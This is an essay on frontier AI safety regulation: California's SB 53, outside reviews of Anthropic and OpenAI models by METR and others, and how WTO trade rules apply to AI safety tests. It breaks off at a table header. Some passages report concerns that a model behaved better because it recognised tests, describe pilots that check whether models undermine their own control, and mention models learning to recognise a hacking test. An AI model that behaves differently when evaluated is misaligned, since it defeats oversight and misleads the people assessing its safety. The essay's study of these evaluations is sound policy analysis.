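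When Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI and Anthropic already had safety frameworks, dated April and May 2025 respectively. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set a "High" threshold for cyberattacks. A model would reach it if it removed existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by carrying out whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI committed not to release such a model without sufficient safeguards.

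Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had formal thresholds for weapons and automated AI research, but not for cyberattacks, which it listed as a capability that needed more investigation. The same model could therefore have triggered stronger safeguards at OpenAI without crossing a formal threshold at Anthropic. Anthropic later covered cyberattacks in a separate framework published to comply with SB 53, so the law may have helped narrow this difference.

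Even where both companies had a threshold, they defined it differently. For AI research, OpenAI asked whether a model would help each of its researchers as much as a strong mid-career engineer working as their assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Anthropic asked whether a model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher. A model could be an excellent assistant and still be unable to do a junior employee's whole job. If both companies reported that their models were below their own thresholds, a regulator couldn't conclude that the models were equally capable.

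Developers have kept revising their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. Constantin reports that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules after the July break-in. Some revision is sensible, because a threshold written for last year's models may be badly worded for this year's. But outsiders have no common standard for judging whether a revision improved a rule or only made it easier to meet.

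In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz 2026), the critic Nathan Calvin calls Anthropic's separate framework a weaker supplement to its Responsible Scaling Policy and says the framework contains nothing binding on the company's internal use of models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended having two documents as necessary for flexibility. SB 53 seems to permit this, because developers must describe how they manage risks from internal use, but the description can be modest. If a company puts its more ambitious promises in another document, California will find those promises harder to enforce.

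### What outside assessors may see and publish

SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it uses third parties, but it doesn't require an outside assessment. Companies have started to arrange assessments anyway, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has done several.

In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. But METR found weaknesses in the report's reasoning and worried that the model might have behaved better in tests because it recognised them. METR also said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release wouldn't have had that evidence.

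In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reached a similar but harsher conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to block publication or redact the review but did neither.

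Two weeks later METR published a deeper inquiry into AI research, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, this time for the models of mid-July, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. So even a reviewer with extensive private data can be unsure whether one company's models have crossed a single threshold.

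Readers can't check much of that inquiry. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered. This is much better than publishing nothing, but readers have to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

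Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun working inside the company with access like an employee's, and it compared the arrangement to examiners stationed inside banks. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, though it can require narrow redactions. The comparison with banks makes the arrangement sound somewhat stronger than it is, because bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers and METR is there by invitation.

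OpenAI has agreed to more limited pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning and some of OpenAI's private alignment tests. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. It pays for computing but doesn't pay Transluce.

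The July break-in involved models that OpenAI was testing internally, and Transluce can't publish results about such models while they remain unreleased. Transluce's full findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them, but the agreement doesn't entitle the public or a regulator to see them.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot in which a team of six works at OpenAI to find out whether models try to undermine the alignment or control of themselves or their successors. Apollo insisted on the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under. It may need that right, because EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that the access limits might prevent a definite finding.

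Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the pilots fall short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's promise to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Transluce confirms that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Access terms differ so much between companies, and even between assessors at one company, that two reassuring reports may rest on very different evidence. A shared standard for access would be easier to write than a pass mark for hacking, and probably more useful at present.

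### Where the law stands now

California is setting up a system of AI auditors before deciding whether to require developers to use them. According to Moses, the law SB 813 creates a voluntary class of government-approved auditors, and the state must publish the criteria for approving them by 1 May 2027. An audit would be relevant evidence in a later lawsuit over harm from a developer's AI, but it wouldn't settle the case. Another law, AB 1405, will require AI auditors to register and meet independence and reporting rules from 2029.

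In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up this work and make nonbinding recommendations on compulsory verification, embedded auditors and emergency shutdown by mid-November. As of 17 November, Moses still found nothing in California law that sets a substantive safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

SB 53 was still in force then, but it faced pressure from the federal government. The Department of Justice has a task force that targets state AI laws, including California's. Mowshowitz also describes a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress, which would replace significant parts of state law with federal rules. Neither the draft nor the task force can displace a state law by itself, but companies deciding how much to invest in compliance have to allow for the possibility that Congress or a court will.

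New York's counterpart, the RAISE Act, also relies on frameworks that developers write, but it gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53.

### How trade rules reach a state law

The *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* (TBT Agreement) covers California's technical regulations through the United States' obligations, although California itself isn't a WTO member. The agreement counts states and provinces as local governments. Under Article 3, the United States must take "such reasonable measures as may be available" to ensure that their technical regulations follow the same main rules as federal ones. The federal government must not require or encourage a state to break those rules.

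The United States must notify other members of technical regulations planned by governments directly below the federal level, such as California's, but not those planned by cities. It doesn't have to notify them of a state rule whose technical content is substantially the same as that of a federal rule it has already notified. Article 7 has similar rules for conformity assessment, so it could cover a safety test that California required for foreign models.

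SB 53 probably isn't a technical regulation, because it requires a company to publish and follow a framework but doesn't specify what characteristics a model must have. If California replaced the companies' thresholds with a single threshold that models had to meet, the case for applying Article 3 would be much stronger, provided that a model counts as a product. If a model is a service, GATS contains a similar duty to take reasonable measures to ensure that regional and local governments comply.

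Article 3 leaves some doubt about how hard the federal government must try to make states comply. "Reasonable measures" suggests that it needn't do the impossible, but another paragraph of the article makes each member "fully responsible" for the observance of the rules. A foreign government that objected to a Californian test would bring its complaint against the United States, and federal officials would have to defend California's law.

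A foreign developer couldn't use the agreement to overturn the test in an American court, because Congress's 1994 statute approving the WTO agreements lets only the federal government sue to invalidate a state law for conflicting with them. An administration that wanted to protect California's test could decline to sue and argue that it had taken every reasonable measure. One that already wanted to remove the state's AI laws would have another legal argument for doing so.

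## China's complaint about the EU AI Act at the World Trade Organization

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and on 11 November the EU notified the draft to the WTO's TBT Committee. This let other governments comment while the European Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the text. China raised a specific trade concern about the draft in March 2022. It returned to the subject at later meetings but had not started a legal dispute by the end of 2025.

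A government that notifies a rule must tell other members the rule's purpose. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (Azevedo, 2024) lists the EU's stated aims as preventing deceptive practices and protecting consumers, protecting health or safety, setting quality requirements, and harmonising rules. The EU said the draft was limited to "the minimum necessary requirements" for protecting people's safety and fundamental rights. The draft covered AI systems sold on their own as well as those built into physical products, so the EU was notifying rules for software to a committee that deals with goods.

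### What China asked for

China made eight points in its opening statement, according to *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements?* (Lachmann, 2025), a study of WTO members' complaints about digital products. One was that the draft defined an AI system too broadly. The Commission's definition covered software made with any technique on a list that ranged from machine learning to ordinary statistical methods, so it could have included a lot of software that few people would call AI. The EU replied that it wanted a technology-neutral definition so that it would last, and that it had built on the definition used by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose AI principles many governments follow.

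China also asked the EU to drop a provision letting market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products on sale, access the source code of AI systems. The EU answered that an authority would have to give reasons for its request and would need the code to check whether a high-risk system complied. In the EU's view, this balanced intellectual property and safety.

In November 2022 and during 2023, China questioned the conformity assessment procedures and asked whether the penalties were proportionate. The EU replied that providers would follow the procedures in the relevant legislation, and that the fines were based on those in existing laws such as the GDPR, its data protection law.

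Canada also had an interest in the draft. Global Affairs Canada's *Meeting of the CETA Committee on Trade in Goods* (2022) lists the AI Act among the technical barriers on the agenda when Canadian and EU officials met on 8 March 2022.

The 2021 draft placed no duties on frontier models, so China's opening points can't have been about such duties. But China's objection to source code access would apply to frontier models too, because Article 92 of the final Act lets the Commission request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to evaluate it.

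### Did the complaint change the law?

China later shortened its list and stopped asking for a new definition of AI. Lachmann doesn't think this shows the two sides were moving closer. In his view the EU limited the exchange to "clarification to others, but not to input from others", and its definition stayed broad.

Comparing the 2021 proposal with the final Act gives a more mixed picture. Lachmann's account of the definition relies on an analysis of an early compromise draft. The final Act dropped the list of techniques, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so the definition did become somewhat narrower. The Act still lets authorities access the source code of high-risk systems, but only after finding that testing and documents weren't enough. The maximum fine rose from 6% of worldwide turnover to 7%, while the fine for most other breaches fell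 from 4% to 3%.

Several of these changes matched what China wanted, but that is weak evidence that China caused them. Parliament and the member states bargained over the text for about three years, under heavy lobbying from companies, and had their own reasons for each change. Lachmann is therefore probably right that the complaint had little influence. Azevedo also found the committee's discussions superficial, since members raised important questions but neither examined them closely nor proposed technical solutions. She adds that governments often settle such matters bilaterally without publishing the outcome, so some influence could be missing from the minutes.

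The EU also had little room to compromise, because it presents the AI Act as proof of a distinctly European approach to technology. Lachmann expects a trade concern to change secondary and technical points at most. Those points could still matter a good deal for a frontier safety test, because the number of attempts a tester must make, or the list of laboratories a regulator accepts, can determine which companies pass and what it costs them.

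### Does the TBT Agreement cover AI rules?

The EU acted as though the TBT Agreement applied to the AI Act when it notified the draft and answered China in the TBT Committee. In 2003, by contrast, South Korea responded to a complaint about its standard for wireless internet software by saying the matter belonged under GATS, the WTO's treaty on services. Lachmann finds that governments have recently stopped making such objections. The TBT Committee has also held sessions on AI, including one in November 2025 on standards for critical and emerging technologies.

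Still, the EU's conduct doesn't settle whether the TBT Agreement applies to the AI Act. The agreement covers "all products" but expressly excludes services, and a government that notifies a measure can later deny in a dispute that the agreement applies. Azevedo points out that nobody criticises a member for notifying too much. The notification forms suggest that members haven't thought hard about the question. The EU filed the AI Act under "information technology", a heading from a catalogue of standards, while Kenya filed its code of practice for AI applications under the customs heading for electrical machinery.

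Even if an AI system is a product, a rule about it is a technical regulation only if it applies to an identifiable product, lays down characteristics of that product, and is mandatory. The AI Act is clearly mandatory, but Azevedo doubts whether requirements on privacy or human rights describe technical characteristics of a system. In a 2014 dispute over EU rules on seal products, the Appellate Body, the WTO's court of appeal, said that the definition covers a production method only if the method has a "sufficient nexus" to the product's characteristics. It declined to specify exactly which methods qualify.

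A WTO panel, which hears a dispute before any appeal, interpreted "product characteristics" more broadly in a case that Malaysia brought over palm oil. The panel found that the EU was regulating product characteristics when it set the criteria for a biofuel to count as renewable. By the same reasoning, "safe enough to release" could be a characteristic of a model, and a law that required models to pass a dangerous-capability evaluation could be a technical regulation. A duty to report incidents would be harder to classify as one, because it concerns the developer's conduct.

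### One model in four forms

The answer also depends on how the model reaches the customer. If a model is built into a warehouse robot, the TBT Agreement almost certainly applies to rules about how the robot behaves. The TBT Committee already discusses software in cars and phones. Benifei (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Trade*, a discussion paper for a parliamentary conference on the WTO, also says that AI affects goods when manufacturers build it into them. But if the robot sends its camera images to a model on a distant server, a rule about that model may affect both a good and a service. The Appellate Body held in *EC – Bananas III* (1997) that one measure can fall under the rules for both goods and services.

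A developer could also sell the model on a disk. The disk is a good with its own tariff heading, but a government might argue that the rule concerns only the model stored on the disk. China made a similar argument about films in a dispute with the United States over publications and audiovisual products. The Appellate Body rejected it in 2009 because content and its physical carrier can together form a good. The TBT Agreement therefore probably applies to a model sold on a disk, though hardly anyone sells a frontier model this way.

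Downloads are the most disputed case. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who downloads them and has enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help. One argument is that a downloaded file does the same job as a disk, so the law should treat them alike. The opposing argument is that nothing physical crosses the border, so customs officers have nothing to classify. The EU has long treated electronic deliveries as services, while the United States has been more willing to compare them with goods.

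In the audiovisual dispute, the Appellate Body also found that China's promise to open "sound recording distribution services" covered music sent over the internet. That makes GATS the more likely treaty for downloaded weights, but the Appellate Body was interpreting one country's promise and didn't decide whether a file is a good or a service. Azevedo mentions a third possibility, that AI is a matter of intellectual property, and observes that WTO members are avoiding the question.

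When a customer uses the model over the internet, the developer's servers run it and send back an answer. This looks like a service, so GATS probably applies. Lachmann traces the WTO's principle of "technological neutrality" to a 2005 panel report on internet gambling. Under that principle, a country that has promised to admit a service from abroad can't shut it out merely because it arrives over the internet.

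A government can cite more than one treaty in a complaint. Soprana (2024), in *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT*, finds that the EU AI Act's bans on certain uses of AI could conflict with both agreements. China has since done this with another EU proposal, a revision of the Cybersecurity Act that would bar suppliers from 18 sectors if they come from countries the EU considers risky. China's Ministry of Commerce said that the revision could violate the TBT Agreement, GATS, the main treaty on goods and the agreement on subsidies, as well as the EU's commitments on services. Feng (2026), in *China Raises Concerns Over EU Cybersecurity Act Revision and Industrial Accelerator Act*, reported in May that China had taken the matter to the WTO. In June China raised it in the Council for Trade in Services, according to Third World Network.

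### What GATS would demand

GATS leaves governments more freedom than the TBT Agreement does, and its obligations vary by country. Its most general duty is to treat suppliers from one WTO member no worse than those from another, apart from exemptions that a member listed in advance. Most other duties depend on each member's schedule, which lists the service sectors it has opened and the conditions it attached. In those sectors, subject to those conditions, the member must treat foreign suppliers no worse than its own and avoid limits such as a quota on the number of suppliers.

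Most members wrote their schedules in the 1990s, so a lawyer would have to fit a chatbot into an older category such as data processing. A commitment can also cover more than the government intended. In the gambling dispute, Antigua and Barbuda challenged American laws against online betting. The United States had opened "other recreational services (except sporting)" and insisted that it had never meant to include gambling. The Appellate Body held that the commitment did cover gambling, and that a complete ban on supplying it from abroad amounted to a quota of zero.

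The EU has made broad commitments on computer services, so a foreign developer's government could use the same argument against a rule that kept an unsafe model off the European market. The EU could reasonably reply that a safety test sets a quality requirement that any number of suppliers can meet, whereas the American ban shut out every foreign supplier, however honest. If that reply failed, the EU could still invoke the GATS exceptions for matters such as health and public order.

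Unlike the TBT Agreement, GATS doesn't require members to use relevant international standards as a basis for national rules. In a sector where a member has made commitments, it must not undo them through technical standards or licensing requirements that are unclear or needlessly burdensome. A panel judging this takes account of the international standards the member applies. If a frontier model reached over the internet is a service, a weak ISO standard would therefore constrain a state much less than it would under the TBT Agreement.

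GATS also imposes a weaker duty to warn other countries. Members must report significant new laws on listed services at least once a year, but they don't have to circulate drafts for comment. In 2021 a group of members including the EU, the United States and China agreed to publish draft licensing rules and technical standards in advance where practicable. Even so, if the EU had treated the AI Act purely as a law on services, China would have had no right to the early notification that led to its complaint.

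### Who raises digital concerns

Lachmann counted 47 specific trade concerns about the intangible side of digital products in the TBT Committee from 2000 to the last meeting before the 2025 summer break, 25 of them since 2020. Azevedo, using broader criteria, had found 51 by July 2024, compared with around 500 notified measures on digital products. The table gives Lachmann's figures for the four most active members. The last column adds up to more than 47 because several members can raise the same concern.

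| WTO member | Concerns about its own measures | Concerns it raised |
|---|---|---|
| China | 19 | 21 |
| European Union | 16 | 18 |
| United States | 3 | 25 |
| Japan | 0 | 17 |

All but one of the 47 concerns involved China, the EU or the United States in some role; the exception was a South Korean complaint about Russian vehicle rules. China raised 14 of the 16 concerns about EU measures, so its complaint about the AI Act fits a long-running pattern. The United States has rarely had to defend itself, which Lachmann links to its reluctance to write comprehensive rules.

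Smaller developing countries hardly appear, although the committee is open to every WTO member. This may be partly because they have few digital exports to defend. Small countries evidently can use the procedure when their own trade is at stake. The WTO's June list, *New Specific Trade Concerns* (2023), shows Chile, Colombia, Cuba and Guatemala supporting an American complaint about Irish rules on alcohol, and China alone objecting to the EU's cybersecurity rules for products with digital elements.

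Their absence still puts them at a disadvantage, because a government with no AI industry may one day want to copy a foreign safety test, or to complain that it can't afford one, and it will have had no part in the arguments that shaped the test. Some smaller countries have focused on other forums. Singapore, Chile and New Zealand founded a separate agreement on the digital economy, but of the three only New Zealand has joined in the digital concerns raised at the WTO.

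### When a voluntary standard isn't voluntary

China's complaint concerned a binding law, whereas many of the complaints about China concern documents that Beijing calls voluntary. In 2017, for example, the United States objected to a Chinese draft standard on cybersecurity for internet-connected vehicles. The standard didn't appear to come from the government, but the United States argued that it reflected what the authorities wanted and would become a requirement in practice.

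If the Americans were right, a foreign carmaker had little choice but to comply. The label also matters legally, because the TBT Agreement holds governments to stricter rules on technical regulations than on voluntary standards. A government that can get companies to follow a standard without making it compulsory avoids some of those rules.

The EU has used the same defence. When China complained about European IT security certification, the EU answered that the standard was voluntary and that a company would face no significant consequences for not having a certificate. This argument would be harder to make about harmonised standards under the AI Act, because a company that ignores them gives up the presumption of conformity.

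Such complaints can have some effect. In July 2022 Japan objected in the TBT Committee to a recommended Chinese standard on the security of office devices such as printers, and by November it had also raised the matter in two other WTO bodies. Lachmann reads Japan's latest statements as a sign that its concerns had eased considerably. But other members had repeated their complaints about China's Cybersecurity Law and Encryption Law 26 and 27 times between 2017 and November 2025, and Lachmann sees no willingness by China to adapt these laws.

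### What happens if nobody gives way

By late November 2025, WTO members had made more than 61,000 notifications and raised 886 specific trade concerns under the TBT Agreement. They had brought far fewer formal disputes, with 57 involving the agreement up to 30 November 2024. Of these, 11 led to findings under the agreement. All 11 were also raised as specific trade concerns, though in one case only after the dispute had begun. None of the digital concerns had become a dispute by the end of 2025.

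These figures don't show that talking usually resolves a concern. The TBT Committee has recorded only 25 concerns as resolved or partly resolved, and none was digital. That number is probably too low, because members have had little reason to report a success. When the WTO's Council for Trade in Goods asked its members in 2025 what had happened to their concerns, the answers suggested that close to half were at least partly resolved.

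A government that loses patience can ask for a panel. The panel's report becomes binding once WTO members adopt it, but they can't adopt it while an appeal is pending. The Appellate Body hasn't been able to hear new appeals since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of new members, and it still wasn't functioning when Lachmann published his study in December 2025. The losing side can therefore "appeal into the void", which leaves the case undecided until the Appellate Body can hear appeals again.

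China and the EU have a way around this problem. Both belong to the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, whose participants agree to send appeals to arbitrators instead of the WTO's defunct Appellate Body. EEAS's *EU Statement at the 9th Trade Policy Review* (2024) thanks China for its cooperation on the arrangement. In July 2025, arbitrators acting under it ruled largely for the EU in a dispute over Chinese court orders that stopped patent holders from suing abroad. If China brought a case against the AI Act, the EU couldn't block a ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body.

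China may not want such a ruling. Lachmann suggests that governments sometimes hold back from a dispute because they might want to use the same kind of measure themselves. China already requires security assessments for some generative AI services offered to its public, and other governments could cite a judgment limiting European checks on AI to challenge China's checks.

Winning would also take years. A government that loses gets a reasonable period to change its rule and owes nothing for the harm done in the meantime. The winner may retaliate, usually by raising tariffs, only if the loser fails to comply. A state could apply a frontier safety test to several generations of models before anyone forced it to stop, and it would probably have rewritten the test by then.

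The United States has not joined the arbitration arrangement. If it challenged a European safety test and won before a panel, the EU could block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case, although the EU has said that it prefers arbitration. The United States could do the same if the EU won a case against an American rule. An American administration that wants a foreign AI rule changed quickly therefore has more to gain from direct pressure, such as threatening tariffs, than from a WTO case.

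## The sardines dispute: when a state must follow an international standard

No complaint about AI rules has led to a WTO ruling, so a government that wants to know whether it must follow an ISO standard on AI has to work from cases about other products. In the most important of these, the EU lost to Peru in 2002 because its rule on which tinned fish companies could sell as "sardines" contradicted an international food standard.

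The duty to follow such standards comes from Article 2.4 of the TBT Agreement. If a state needs a technical regulation, and a relevant international standard exists or is nearly finished, the state must use the standard, or the relevant parts of it, "as a basis for" the regulation. The state is exempt if the standard would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve its legitimate objectives, for instance because of the local climate or a fundamental technological problem. *International Standards and the WTO TBT Agreement* (Wijkström and McDaniels, 2013) observes that this leaves governments some choice over which standard they use and how, and that the mixture of duty and flexibility has caused tension in committee meetings, negotiations and disputes.

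### Peru's tins

A 1989 EU regulation reserved the name "sardines" for preserved fish of one species, *Sardina pilchardus*, which lives mainly in the eastern North Atlantic, the Mediterranean and the Black Sea. Peru exports a different species, *Sardinops sagax*, from the eastern Pacific. Under the regulation, a Peruvian exporter couldn't label a tin "sardines", or even "Peruvian sardines".

Peru relied on a standard from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the food standards body of two UN agencies. The standard dates from 1978 and covers 21 species. It reserves the plain word "sardines" for the European fish, but sellers may call the other species "X sardines", where X is a country, a region, the species or its common name. The label must respect local law and custom and must not mislead consumers.

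According to InforMEA, a database of environmental law, Peru requested consultations, the first step in a WTO dispute, on 20 March 2001. The Appellate Body issued its report, the WTO's *European Communities* (2002), eighteen months later. It rejected most of the EU's arguments but agreed with the EU about the burden of proof.

### What the Appellate Body decided

The EU first argued that Article 2.4 applied only to new regulations, and so not to its own, which predated the TBT Agreement. The Appellate Body held that the duty covers any regulation still in force. It agreed with the panel that a state could otherwise avoid an international standard by legislating before the standard appeared. If a country adopts its own hacking test for AI models in 2027 and ISO publishes a standard for such tests in 2029, the country can't defend its test merely by saying that the test came first.

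The EU also argued that the Codex standard wasn't "relevant", because it covered many species and the regulation covered only one. The Appellate Body compared this to saying that a minimum driving age of 16 has nothing to do with people under 16. A standard is relevant if it bears on the subject of the regulation, which is an easy test to pass.

A harder question was whether a standard had to be adopted by consensus to count, as the EU maintained. The TBT Agreement borrows much of its vocabulary from an ISO/IEC guide, which defines a standard as a document "established by consensus". The agreement's own definition omits those words, and a note attached to it adds that the agreement also covers documents not based on consensus. The Appellate Body concluded that the drafters had left the words out deliberately. It did not find that Codex members had disagreed about sardines, since the evidence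 didn't show whether they had.

This part of the ruling makes votes in SC 42 more important, because a country could have to use a technical specification as a basis for its own law even if it voted against the specification or isn't on the committee.

The EU next argued that it had used the Codex standard, because its regulation matched the clause that reserves the plain name for the European fish. It thought a "rational relationship" between a standard and a regulation was enough. The WTO report requires "a very strong and very close relationship" but does not define it in general. It decides the case on the minimum condition that a regulation can't be based on a standard it contradicts. It adds that a regulator must take account of every relevant part of the standard. The Codex standard let Peru sell "Peruvian sardines" and the EU regulation forbade it, so the two contradicted each other.

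A state can use a standard as a basis without copying it. In an earlier dispute about hormone-treated beef, the Appellate Body held that a food safety rule "based on" a standard need not conform to it, and it used that case as a guide in the sardines dispute. So a state can probably add requirements on points that a standard leaves open. Suppose an international standard requires testers to record how many attempts a model gets at a hacking task. A law that requires at least a hundred attempts builds on the standard. But if the standard let the developer choose the number, the same law would look much more like the EU's ban on the name "Peruvian sardines". Companies that want to limit future regulation therefore have a reason to press for such permissions while a committee is drafting a standard.

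### Who has to prove that the standard works

The panel that first heard the case had required the EU to prove that the Codex standard was ineffective or inappropriate. The Appellate Body reversed this, holding that the complaining country must prove that the standard is both effective (able to achieve the regulating state's objectives) and appropriate (suited to those objectives). Peru worried that it might be unable to find out what the objectives were. The Appellate Body replied that a state must explain its regulation on request and keep an office to answer enquiries, and that more information comes out during the dispute.

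This is the most valuable part of the ruling for a state with its own frontier safety test. Such a state might want to keep off the market any model that could help an amateur shut down a power grid, and a trading partner might complain that the state should have relied on ISO/IEC 42001. The partner would have to prove that orderly management at the developer is enough to keep such models off the market. It would probably fail, because a company certified under the standard can decide for itself how much risk to accept.

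The state also chooses how safe it wants to be. *Digital trade in the WTO TBT Committee* (Locks, 2023), a presentation by a lawyer in the WTO's secretariat, describes the agreement as preserving each member's right to pursue legitimate objectives "at levels they consider appropriate". In the sardines dispute (*EC – Sardines*), the Appellate Body drew a parallel with the WTO's food safety agreement, which lets a state depart from an international standard to get more protection than the standard offers, provided it has assessed the risk properly.

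Peru won even though it had to prove its case. The EU gave three objectives (market transparency, consumer protection and fair competition), which all depended on the claim that Europeans understand "sardines" to mean only *Sardina pilchardus*. The panel accepted that the Codex standard would be inadequate if this were true. But the panel had evidence that dictionaries and several member states' own regulations used the word more broadly, and a letter from a British consumers' association saying that Europeans could buy many kinds of sardines for decades before the regulation. The panel found that nobody had established that consumers in most member states had always linked the name with one species.

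That finding is awkward because it seems to mean the EU still had to prove its claim. The Appellate Body let the finding stand because Peru had supplied enough evidence anyway. A regulator that rejects an international AI test as too weak would therefore be unwise to rely on the burden of proof alone. It should have evidence ready, such as models that passed the test and then did something dangerous outside it.

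### The dolphin agreement that countries could join only by invitation

Ten years later, the Appellate Body had to decide which bodies can produce an international standard. In the eastern tropical Pacific, some fishing crews catch tuna by surrounding dolphins with nets. The United States didn't let sellers label this tuna "dolphin-safe". A regional treaty, the Agreement on the International Dolphin Conservation Program, allowed its own label on such tuna if the crew killed no dolphins. Mexico argued that the United States should have based its rules on the treaty's definition.

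The panel agreed with Mexico that the definition was a relevant international standard, but found that Mexico hadn't proved it could achieve the American objectives at the level of protection the United States had chosen. The WTO Appellate Body's report, *United States* (2012), holds that the definition wasn't an international standard. An international standard must come from a body that has "recognized activities in standardization" and is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. A country could join the dolphin agreement only if the existing parties decided by consensus to invite it. Mexico called the invitation a formality. The Appellate Body said this would be true only if every country that expressed an interest received one automatically, and Mexico hadn't shown that. Mexico still won the dispute, because the American rules discriminated against its tuna.

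*Tuna* (2012), a blog post on trade law, points out that the WTO itself would fail this test of openness. It also notes that the case sets a more demanding benchmark for voluntary standards than international law sets for treaties, which need only the consent of states. The difference makes sense because an international standard, unlike a treaty, can limit the laws of countries that had no part in writing it and never agreed to join.

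The ruling would affect any group of governments that wrote AI tests. Suppose a dozen AI safety institutes agreed on a common hacking test and admitted new members only when all twelve consented. Other states would have no duty under Article 2.4 to use the test, however good it was. If the institutes opened membership to every WTO member at every stage of drafting, they might qualify as an international standardising body. The TBT Agreement contains no list of approved bodies. According to the WTO report, a body can have recognised activities in standardisation even if it has written only one standard and mostly does other work. It helps if many countries take part, if governments accept the resulting standard, and if the body follows WTO members' principles for international standards.

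### The six principles

The TBT Committee, on which every WTO member sits, agreed on six principles for international standards in 2000. Locks summarises them:

- **Transparency:** the body makes its work programme and proposals accessible and leaves enough time for comments.
- **Openness:** every WTO member has the right to take part at all levels of standard-setting.
- **Impartiality and consensus:** the process favours no member, region or supplier, and the body has procedures for seeking consensus.
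- **Effectiveness and relevance:** standards respond to regulatory and market needs and to scientific and technological developments, and don't harm competition or innovation.
- **Coherence:** the body cooperates with other international bodies to avoid overlap.
- **Development dimension:** the body promotes the participation of developing countries and takes their constraints into account.

These principles have gained legal weight. The panel in the sardines dispute treated them as a policy preference that didn't control the meaning of Article 2.4. In the tuna dispute, the Appellate Body classed the committee's decision as a later agreement between the parties to the treaty, which judges may use to interpret the treaty. It used the decision to assess whether a body is open and whether governments recognise its work.

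The Appellate Body expressly left open whether an international standard must also be based on consensus. *EC – Sardines* remains the clearest authority, and it indicates that consensus is not required. But a country that lost a vote in SC 42 could now cite the third principle and would have a somewhat better argument than the EU had in 2002.

The fourth principle matters for AI because tests become outdated quickly. A committee that kept a hacking test in force after models had learned to recognise it would be neglecting technological developments. But a state would have a more direct defence under Article 2.4, because a test that no longer separates dangerous models from safe ones can't achieve the state's objective. The complaining country would have to prove that the test still can.

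### The reward for copying a standard

Article 2.5 gives governments a reason to follow international standards closely. If a regulation is "in accordance with" a relevant international standard and pursues an objective named in the agreement, it is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. Another country can rebut the presumption with evidence. Unlike the EU's presumption of conformity, which helps companies show regulators that they comply, this presumption helps governments defend their regulations against challenges from trading partners.

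The named objectives are national security, preventing deceptive practices, and protecting human health or safety, animals and plants, and the environment. A state could cite national security or human safety to defend a law against models that help with cyberattacks. A law against hiring software that discriminates might not get the presumption even if it followed an ISO standard exactly, because fundamental rights are not on the list. Its objective could still be legitimate, since the agreement allows for objectives that aren't listed.

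"In accordance with" also seems to require a closer match than "as a basis for". A state that takes an international testing procedure and adds its own pass mark may well comply with Article 2.4 but lose the presumption in Article 2.5. The safest course for a trade ministry is therefore to copy the standard without additions.

This favours whoever writes the standard. If a few companies get their own testing methods into an ISO text, governments can adopt those methods at little legal risk, and the companies will already comply. A government that wants a stricter test has to collect evidence and pay lawyers to defend the test. Small countries will find that hardest, and few of them have had any influence on the text.

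Australia tried to use Article 2.5 to defend a 2011 law that requires every brand of cigarettes to come in the same plain packet without logos. Cuba, the Dominican Republic, Honduras and Indonesia challenged the law at the WTO. Australia argued that guidelines under the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, which recommend plain packaging, were an international standard.

The panel rejected this argument in 2018. The McCabe Centre for Law and Cancer's *The Australia* (2021) explains that a standard must provide rules, guidelines or characteristics "for common and repeated use". The tobacco guidelines advised countries on how to carry out a treaty and left each one free to adapt the advice, so two countries could follow them and require different packets. Third World Network reports that the panel called the guidelines important guidance but found that Australia hadn't shown them to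 be a standard for plain packaging.

Australia won the dispute anyway, because the complainants couldn't prove that plain packaging restricted trade more than necessary. According to the McCabe Centre for Law and Cancer, the panel stressed that the complainants had to prove this whether or not the guidelines were a standard. So the presumption makes a government's case easier, but a government with good evidence can win without it.

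### Four AI documents under these tests

It is uncertain whether a frontier model is a product and whether a state's safety rule is a technical regulation. Assuming both are true, the table applies the tests from the three disputes to four documents that a trading partner might tell the state to follow.

| Document | Is the body open to all WTO members? | Is the text a standard? | Does it cover severe harm from frontier models? | May a state demand more? |
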